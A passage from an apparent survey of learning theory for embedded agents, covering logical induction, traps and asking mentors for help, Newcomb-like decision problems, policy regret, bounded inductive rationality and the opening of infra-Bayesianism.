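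Neither method assumes that data come from a probability distribution, and logical induction works for any computable deductive process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that logical inductors, given enough computing time, can also learn from empirical data as universally as Solomonoff induction does.

They differ most in how quickly they learn. In the earlier example, weighted majority's expected regret was under 4% of rounds. The construction above implies a far weaker bound. Since the firm gains less than $1 and its other entries lose at most $2, trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Consider a trader that waits for the proof of one sentence and then buys a share every day the price is below 95 cents, with smaller orders just above that price. It gains at least 5 cents per share and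 needs a budget of $1. If it is the hundredth trader on the list, the bound allows the price to stay below 95 cents for about 1.5 × 10^32 days after the sentence is proved.

Even this bound limits only the number of such days, not when they occur. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor, no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function would let one decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a price that falls outside a margin after the day given for it. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search eventually finds a violation of a small enough margin. One search would always end, which is impossible because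 no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems.

Better programming can't remove this limit. But the proof depends on covering all theorems, so it doesn't rule out computable rates for narrower families of sentences.

### Kosoy's objections

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives four reasons why logical induction is not enough for a theory of agents. One is that its guarantee concerns beliefs, while an agent needs a guarantee about how well it achieves its goals. An inductor could assign good probabilities to millions of sentences and still be wrong about the one that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, and they see no obvious way to focus its computation on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

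Kosoy also objects that the guarantees are asymptotic, without useful rates of convergence. She attributes this partly to the inductor learning from a fixed sequence of theorems that it doesn't choose. Waiting for relevant theorems to appear is bound to be extremely inefficient.

Another objection is that the theory doesn't address how much computation is needed. The criterion limits the running time of the traders but not that of the market, and the algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search.

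Finally, the inductor doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning. It might assign high probability to the claim that another method finds the same prices a thousand times faster, but it would keep using brute-force search.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors. This is a reasonable defense of logical induction as a first theory, but it doesn't give Emmy a guarantee she can use in the time she has.

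### Agents that experiment on programs

Kosoy proposes studying *metacognitive agents* instead. Such an agent acts in the outside world and observes it, and can also run programs of its choice and observe their outputs. It learns about computations from these outputs as it would from any other data, and what it learns can change its beliefs about the world.

In one version, the agent's prior over possible worlds is a program that draws worlds at random, for instance from a form of the Solomonoff prior. The program is short, but nobody could work out everything that follows from it. If the real world is computable, the agent can have a hypothesis that describes it exactly, because storing a program doesn't require running it. But the agent doesn't know what its hypotheses imply. The whole truth about computations is uncomputable, so the agent's beliefs about them can't include it, and the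 problem of an incomplete hypothesis class returns for those beliefs.

Experiments on programs are usually safe. A robot might destroy itself by jumping off a ledge to see whether it survives, but it can simulate the jump repeatedly. Kosoy assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough could learn most facts about computations, use them to plan almost as well as an ideal Bayesian, and arguably improve its own learning algorithm.

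*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this as a research direction and states no theorem about how well such an agent performs. The proven results it builds on are about *finite automata*, machines that read a string of symbols and have a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton exactly if they can run it on inputs of their choice and receive a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong hypothesis. The number of queries they need is polynomial in the number of states. For example, an automaton with three states can check whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by three. If a learner proposed that this automaton accepts only strings with no 1s, the string 111 would be a counterexample.

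A metacognitive agent has nobody to give it counterexamples, but it can look for them by testing its hypothesis on random inputs. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 90 independent tests. Emmy can draw these inputs independently from a fixed distribution, which she can't count on when learning from the world. She can also use her current hypothesis to answer questions as they come up and treat every wrong answer as a counterexample, which keeps the total number of mistakes polynomial in the number of states.

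Most programs are not finite automata, and even for automata the number of states can be a poor measure of difficulty. An automaton must have a billion states to check whether the number of 1s in its input is divisible by a billion, though the rule fits on one line. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend on the length of the rule's description rather than on the number of states.

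## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Emmy can recover from proposing the wrong automaton by using a counterexample to try again. But if she misjudges the drop from a ledge and jumps, she may not get another try. Most guarantees for learners that act apply only where every mistake is recoverable.

Regret bounds depend on later steps to average out early mistakes. If a learner's regret after T steps is 10√T, its total regret is 1,000 after 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per step, and 10,000 after a million steps, or 0.01 per step. The average falls like this only if the total loss from each mistake is limited. If one wrong action makes the learner lose 1 on every later step, regret grows in proportion to T, and regret per step doesn't fall toward zero.

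### Two worlds and one choice

Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds. In the first, choosing action A at the first step leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever, and choosing B leads to a reward of 0 on every step. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent knows all this but not which world it is in, and it must choose before it has any evidence.

If it picks A with probability q, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds, whatever q is. The state with permanent zero reward is a trap. Kosoy (2019) gives a similar pair of environments in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

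A Bayesian agent still has a best action here. If it gives the first world a probability of 0.7, choosing A earns 0.7T on average, and no other choice does better according to its beliefs. But the agent has no frequentist guarantee, because in the second world it loses everything. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the Bayesian optimum is NP-hard when traps are possible, including for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in general.

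### Assuming the traps away

Reinforcement learning theory usually excludes traps by assumption. Episodic learning does this by resetting the environment, so no mistake outlasts its episode. Without resets, theorists often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The *diameter* measures how hard this is. It is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

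Suppose the agent can leave the zero-reward state and return to the start, but each attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000. It can always leave the good state at once. The diameter is then about 1,000, and an agent that chooses wrongly at first loses about 1,000 steps of reward, or 0.1% of the possible reward over a million steps. If each attempt succeeded with probability one in a billion, the diameter would be about a billion, and the agent would probably lose the reward from all million steps. Regret bounds without resets therefore grow with the diameter, which is infinite if the environment contains a trap.

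The diameter can be large even when the environment is harmless. For example, if the state includes today's date, the agent can never return to an earlier state. Kosoy proposes dividing the state into a background that the agent can't affect and a foreground that it can, and measuring only the foreground's diameter.

### A password with no traps

Learning can be slow even when every mistake is recoverable. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent types a password one binary digit at a time. A wrong password sends the agent back to the start, and the right one earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent chooses to stay. With a 20-bit password, the diameter is under 40 steps, because an agent that knew the password could finish a wrong attempt and then type the right one.

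An agent that doesn't know the password has to search among about a million possibilities. On average it finds the right one after about 524,000 attempts of 20 steps each, or about 10.5 million steps. Yet the game has a short description, made up of the rules and 20 bits for the password.

The game rules out a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and its diameter. An extra digit adds one bit to the description and about two steps to the diameter, but it doubles the number of passwords. Prediction is much easier because the predictor sees the right answer after every round. By the mixture bound, twenty unknown bits add at most about 14 to its total log loss. The agent, by contrast, learns from a failed attempt only that one password out of a million is wrong.

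Kosoy suggests treating the password as random information, like the results of coin tosses, and letting the bound depend mainly on the structured part of the description. This would be a better bound, but it remains unproved.

### Agents that try everything

Another way to get a guarantee is to compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that is still possible.

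Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that it is still dangerous. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Then, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or, from some time on, the agent has no recognizable opportunity to bring it about. The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer do anything that might destroy it, because in the real world this would mean a huge loss of ability.

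The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything again and again. If it stopped trying some course of action after the hundredth time, there would still be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen and where the 101st try leads to maximal rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop. If each try carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000.

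A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as the modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. Ordinary AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple Bayesian agent that can always take a safe reward of 0.5. A second action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.59, so the agent tries it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent settles for the safe reward. It may be giving up a reward of 1 per step forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As an example, one of them never tested his childhood idea that he might be able to fly if he jumped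 from high enough.

### When the errors happen

In the standard online setting, a learner that only makes predictions can't fall into a trap, but one of its predictions may matter far more than the rest. The weighted-majority bound from earlier allowed 372 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that such bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing, so the learner may get a pivotal decision wrong. If nothing similar has come up before, the learner has no basis for getting that decision right.

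The post considers *active learning* as a remedy. The learner looks for inputs on which its hypotheses disagree and asks for the correct answers before anything depends on them. If each answer rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten questions are enough to find the right one among 1,000. But suppose the class consists of one simple rule and 999 variants, each of which differs from the rule on a single input, and that input is different for each variant. If the simple rule is correct, each answer rules out at most one variant, and the learner may need 999 questions. The post warns that a class of programs like the one in Solomonoff induction could cause this problem.

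### Asking a mentor

In the two-world example, a single reliable answer about which action is safe would solve the problem. Kosoy studies an agent that can delegate any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and one of them is true. It acts for itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might take the same action. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an optimal action.

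Under these assumptions, if an agent cares about roughly the next H steps, its total regret grows like H^(3/4) and it delegates about H^(1/4) times. If H becomes 10,000 times larger, regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises only tenfold. The agent can do much better than its advisor, who may choose badly most of the time as long as the choices are safe. However, the worst-case bound contains a factor of N^1.5 for N hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor is about 32,000, and the bound becomes informative only once H reaches about 10^18.

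Cohen and colleagues allow all computable environments. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. The probability that it defers goes to zero, and its expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents and more than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. The guarantee still holds there, because the mentor would be starting from the same trap.

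In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. The difference in payoff is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

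This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the possible situations fall into many small regions, and an agent that knows the safe action in one region learns nothing from it about the others. If the agent rarely asks the mentor, it must guess in most regions. Each wrong guess is slightly risky, but the risks accumulate. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is, in some cases, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

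The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The agent predicts the mentor's choice with a version of weighted majority, and asks the mentor whenever the situation is too far from those in which it has already seen the mentor take the predicted action. It therefore makes few mistakes, and only in familiar situations, where they are nearly harmless. As the number of rounds T grows, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

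The agent may need help for a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions it asks in T rounds grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 10% of the rounds when n = 1 and 72% when n = 10. Halving the share for n = 10 would take about four trillion times as many rounds.

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it never does anything useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to earning rewards in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Under similar assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and then follows its own path, so an agent that falls into a trap adds to its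 regret on every later step. The result is stronger than Mentee's in this respect, but it covers a narrower range of environments. The agent also only has to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance.

### A safe option instead of a mentor

Some agents have nobody to ask but know one safe way to behave. Several papers on learning under safety constraints assume a baseline policy that meets the constraint with a known margin. Suppose expected harm must stay below 0.10 per step, the baseline causes 0.06, and an untried action could cause at most 1. The agent can then try the new action with a probability of up to 4%, since 0.96 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.098. With a smaller margin, it must explore less and learns more slowly. If the possible harm has no limit, this method permits no exploration.

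In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a setting where a mistake can do unlimited harm. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually as situations become less similar to it. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T. Between these extremes, they give an algorithm that acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than T when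 the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As with the mentor results, the bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions increases.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy sketches a way to start from a safe policy and expand it. By exploring with actions known to be safe, an agent may learn that others are safe too, and then explore with those to find more. One would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety it can discover this way. This is a research direction, with no theorem so far. With a rich class of hypotheses, an agent can at best establish safety approximately.

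### Are traps a problem of embeddedness?

Traps are a problem for sequential decisions in general. The two-world example has a trap but none of the features that distinguish Emmy from Alexei. One of the agent's two hypotheses is true, the calculation is trivial, and nothing in the world models or modifies the agent. Alexei would have the same problem in a game he could play only once.

Embeddedness makes irreversible mistakes (traps) harder to assume away. Alexei can usually restart his game, but nobody can reset Emmy's world, and a reset would have to restore Emmy too. Her world also contains other agents with memories. If one of them responds to a single defection by defecting forever, defecting even once as an experiment is a trap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that conventional learning theory would break down in other ways if the other agents' memories could be erased.

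It is also unclear what destruction means for an embedded agent. Cohen and colleagues mention that it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Under both definitions, the mathematical agent continues to choose actions after it is "destroyed". They deliberately leave the definition open, partly because an agent that had arranged to run a copy of itself on another machine might survive the loss of the original.

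The repairs also depend on assumptions that Emmy may not satisfy. Kosoy's agent and Mentee need their hypotheses to include the true environment. The methods of Plaut and his coauthors don't need a model of the world, but they need a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor is a person, that policy comes from a brain that may be as complicated as Emmy herself. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge needed to avoid the traps. For a task that nobody has done, there may be no mentor with that knowledge.

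## Choosing when the environment predicts the choice

Regret is easy to calculate for the robot that chose between corridors, because the reward for a trip down the right corridor is 0.9 whether or not the robot takes it. But if something in the environment has predicted the agent's choice and prepared for it, the reward that a different choice would have brought is no longer obvious.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

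An agent that follows *causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects. The choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever is there, so the agent two-boxes. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the payoff it should expect given that it takes that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000) for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

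In Newcomb's problem, agents who take only one box usually leave rich. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the standard reply that the predictor has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, and that leaving $1,000 behind still gains the agent nothing. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the debate as ongoing.

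In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever would have seemed best before it observed anything. The theory also recommends one-boxing, but it differs from both causal and evidential decision theory in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays on heads. Causal and evidential agents refuse, because once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses them $100.

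Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows she always shows low cards, he will conclude that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents each time. To follow this better policy when she draws a low card, she has to accept a loss of 25 cents so that she would have lost less if she had drawn a high one.

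### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

An agent that can reason about its own program may have trouble even when nothing predicts it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of the game. It searches for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

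Demski and Garrabrant explain that this agent takes the $5 if it has enough time to search. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem, axioms that prove "if P is provable, then P is true" also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. The proof is valid, but P is useless for judging what taking the $10 would be worth.

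Assigning probabilities to its own actions doesn't automatically help an agent choose. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected payoff of taking it. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. For example, an agent that believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits would expect turning right to go badly, and might turn left for that reason alone.

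Forcing the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it real data about each action, so it will discover that taking the $10 earns it $10. However, a random trial shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so stealing may be profitable as an experiment, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

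### Newcomb's problem, repeated

In 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right, an agent that always two-boxes earns $1,000 a round, or $1 million in total. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, one-boxing would have earned it nothing, so it has no regret. An agent that always one-boxes earns $1 billion. But the opaque box was full in every round, and taking the other box as well would have added $1,000 each time, so its total regret is $1 million. A learner that minimizes this kind of regret will learn to two-box.

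Another learner might try each option ten times and compare the average payoffs. The averages are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so it will one-box from then on. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) makes the general point that repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems amounts to evidential decision theory.

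The two learners disagree because their designers measured success differently. One measure holds the contents of the boxes fixed when calculating what the other choice would have earned, which assumes the causal theory. The other averages the payoffs received, which assumes the evidential theory, so neither learner's result is evidence for the theory it was built on.

### Letting the opponent react

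Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to the learner's earlier moves, because it compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding those reactions fixed. A learner can even lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. If some action causes the opponent to give every action the largest possible loss in the next round, a learner that always repeats that action has almost no regret, even though its total loss is nearly as large as possible.

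They propose policy regret instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative actions. The alternatives are usually constant sequences, such as always one-boxing.

For example, suppose a predictor fills the opaque box in the first round, and afterwards only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. Always one-boxing earns $1,000,000 a round and has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is $1,000 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this simple case it does not.

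Arora and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m actions. The learner divides the rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the average result to an ordinary learning algorithm as if it were a single round. With batches of 100 rounds, a learner that switches from two-boxing to one-boxing finds one empty box and then 99 full ones, for an average of $990,000 over the batch. Switching from one-boxing to two-boxing yields an average of $11,000, so the algorithm learns to one-box.

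If losses lie between 0 and 1, and the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds with batches of length τ is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

provided τ is greater than m. For EXP3, a standard algorithm that observes only the payoffs of the actions it takes, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k) with k actions. With two actions, a million rounds, m = 1 and τ = 100, the bound is about 41,250, or roughly 4% of the rounds. In the example, the learner can therefore expect to average at least $958,000 a round. With the best batch length, the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

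No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In the proof, the opponent sets the trap from the previous section. It picks an action that the learner has some probability p of taking in the first round. If the learner takes that action, it loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. The learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is therefore about pT, although its ordinary regret is zero. With two actions, the opponent can choose one for which p is at least one half.

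Policy regret doesn't settle Newcomb's problem itself, in which the predictor responds to the current choice. The answer depends on how one describes the payoffs, and the original philosophical dispute is over which description to use. If the payoffs are a function of the action, with the prediction already included, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000, so even ordinary regret favors one-boxing. If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, ordinary regret favors two-boxing.

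### Predictors that know only the probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that react to an agent's policy, including the probability that it picks each action. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, so the experiment may show that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut the cars off, making journeys much slower.

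The learners in the paper are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the payoff of each action from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. With the usual dollar amounts, an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time earns $990,000 on average when it one-boxes and $991,000 when it two-boxes, because the box is full equally often in both cases. The agent therefore has reason to two-box more. At a 50% chance of one-boxing, the averages are $500,000 and $501,000, and at 1% they are $10,000 and $11,000. As the agent's chance of one-boxing drops from 99% to 1%, its average income falls by almost 99%, even though two-boxing has the higher payoff at every stage.

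Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, the limiting policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that when the agent follows the policy, no other action would do better than the ones it takes. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, so the learner can't converge to the optimal policy. A learner that stops exploring may keep one-boxing because it no longer observes the payoff from two-boxing. The difference between ratifiable and optimal policies resembles the difference between stable and optimal forecasts in performative prediction.

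The learner in the previous example, which compared averages, one-boxed because its predictor anticipated the action itself. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who knows its code can still predict the probability of each choice.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose. If he can predict only the probabilities, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A learner that always favors the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, can't converge to equal probabilities.

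A *softmax* learner, which chooses actions it estimates to be better with higher probability and gradually becomes less random, can do so in some problems. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0, and surviving in either city earns 10. The only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3, which makes both cities worth 20/3. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy if it became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the learner's estimates push it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close, and with probability 1 its policy never converges.

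### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what other choices would have earned by assigning no rewards to the options the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems and observes only the reward, between 0 and 1, of the option it takes.

A problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer illustrates why. A safe option pays 0.5. A second option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent knew it would choose the safe option, it would switch, because the other would pay 1. But if it knew it would switch, the safe option would be better. A deterministic agent has an ordinary regret of 0.5 in every round, whichever option it chooses. Yet always taking the safe option is the best it can do, because it can't earn more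 than 0.5 per round.

In each round, the agent also estimates the reward it will receive. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is *boundedly rational* in the paper's sense if it meets two conditions. First, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards received in these tests fall short of the promised rewards by a total that grows without limit.

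In repeated Newcomb's problem with an always-accurate predictor, the hypothesis "one-box and get $1,000,000" is always correct. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so its own estimate must eventually stay at $1,000,000 or more. Because the agent must not overestimate its rewards, it must earn that much on average, which requires one-boxing in almost every round. The hypothesis "two-box and get $1,001,000" specifies a higher reward, but the actual reward is $1,000,000 lower in every test. The agent can keep rejecting this hypothesis as long as it tests it from time to time.

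Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. If the one-boxing hypothesis has only $10,000, it can still outbid a hypothesis that accurately promises $1,000 for two-boxing. It then receives $1,000,000 and can bid its full promise from the next round on. All hypotheses also receive small allowances, so that even those with bad records can eventually bid again. These allowances shrink over time, and in one version they total less than 24 units of reward over a million rounds, which keeps the agent's average overestimate below 0.000024.

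The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis. Like Emmy, the agent is too big for its own hypothesis class, but the theory doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the agent or its world.

Regret-minimizing learners end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but two boundedly rational agents can learn to cooperate. They can also converge to many other outcomes, including ones close to mutual defection. The criterion for bounded rationality is based only on the reward in the current round, not on effects on later decisions, so it does not protect against traps.

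Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with evidential decision theory. Someone who favors the causal theory could object that refusing to define the rewards of untaken options decides the matter in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues reply with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent one-boxes with probability p. One-boxing pays 0.25 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. Always one-boxing earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always two-boxing has no regret but earns 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

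### What repetition leaves open

An agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and sees the payoffs can compare ways of choosing without knowing why one works better. But what it learns depends on whether it compares actions or policies. In repeated counterfactual mugging, a learner that scores individual actions learns to refuse, because paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. If it instead follows each policy for a long stretch and compares average income, it finds that paying earns about $499,950 a round.

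In a single counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads never finds out what would have happened on tails. Even in Newcomb's problem, an agent that plays once sees the result of only one choice. Learning theory is little help with either decision unless the agent has experience with similar ones.

Kosoy argues in an online discussion that this gap is smaller than it seems. Decision theorists usually assume that the agent already has a model of the world and ask what it should do. But a realistic agent has to learn its model, including the fact that the predictor is reliable. If it learns this by playing against many predictors, it will also learn that one-boxing pays. Kosoy doubts that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging, because it is unclear how an agent could learn from observation that a payment depends on what it would have done in a world that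 never happened. If the agent could commit before the toss to paying, it could test whether the commitment pays off. Kosoy later said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves both problems.

Another participant in the discussion objected that this view has trouble with the last Newcomb problem an agent expects to face. The agent's choice can't affect any later rounds, so it may two-box, and a predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. A predictable one-boxer would do better. Kosoy questioned how the agent could know that the predictor will be right in that round.

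Philosophers disagree about whether a decision rule is at fault if it leads to disaster only because the agent can't bind itself in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests that it can be. Counterfactual mugging is such a case, since causal and evidential agents would both commit to paying if they could do so before the coin toss. Updateless decision theory doesn't need the commitment, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation. An embedded agent often thinks of new possibilities only later.

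Demski and Garrabrant also argue that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how intelligent agents make decisions. A reasonable-looking program can fail the five-and-ten problem even though it involves no unknown facts and no strange predictor. Kosoy's argument is strongest for puzzles that assume an agent knows something no agent could learn, and weaker for actions that an agent can't safely try. A robot deciding whether to jump off a ledge needs to work out what would happen if it jumped, even if it never does.

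## Infra-Bayesianism: learning with partial models

On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy describes Newcomb's problem as a special case of nonrealizability. An agent can't predict its own predictor, so the true environment is missing from its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism to deal with predictors, other learners and worlds too big to model. Unlike ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, its hypotheses don't have to assign a probability to everything that might happen.

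### A hypothesis about half of a sequence

Suppose a learner observes an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it could compute. The learner would like to believe that the even bits are 0 without believing anything about the odd ones. A single probability distribution can't express this, because it also assigns probabilities to the odd bits. Treating them as fair coin tosses, for example, is a claim about them, and it is false if 80% of them are 1s.

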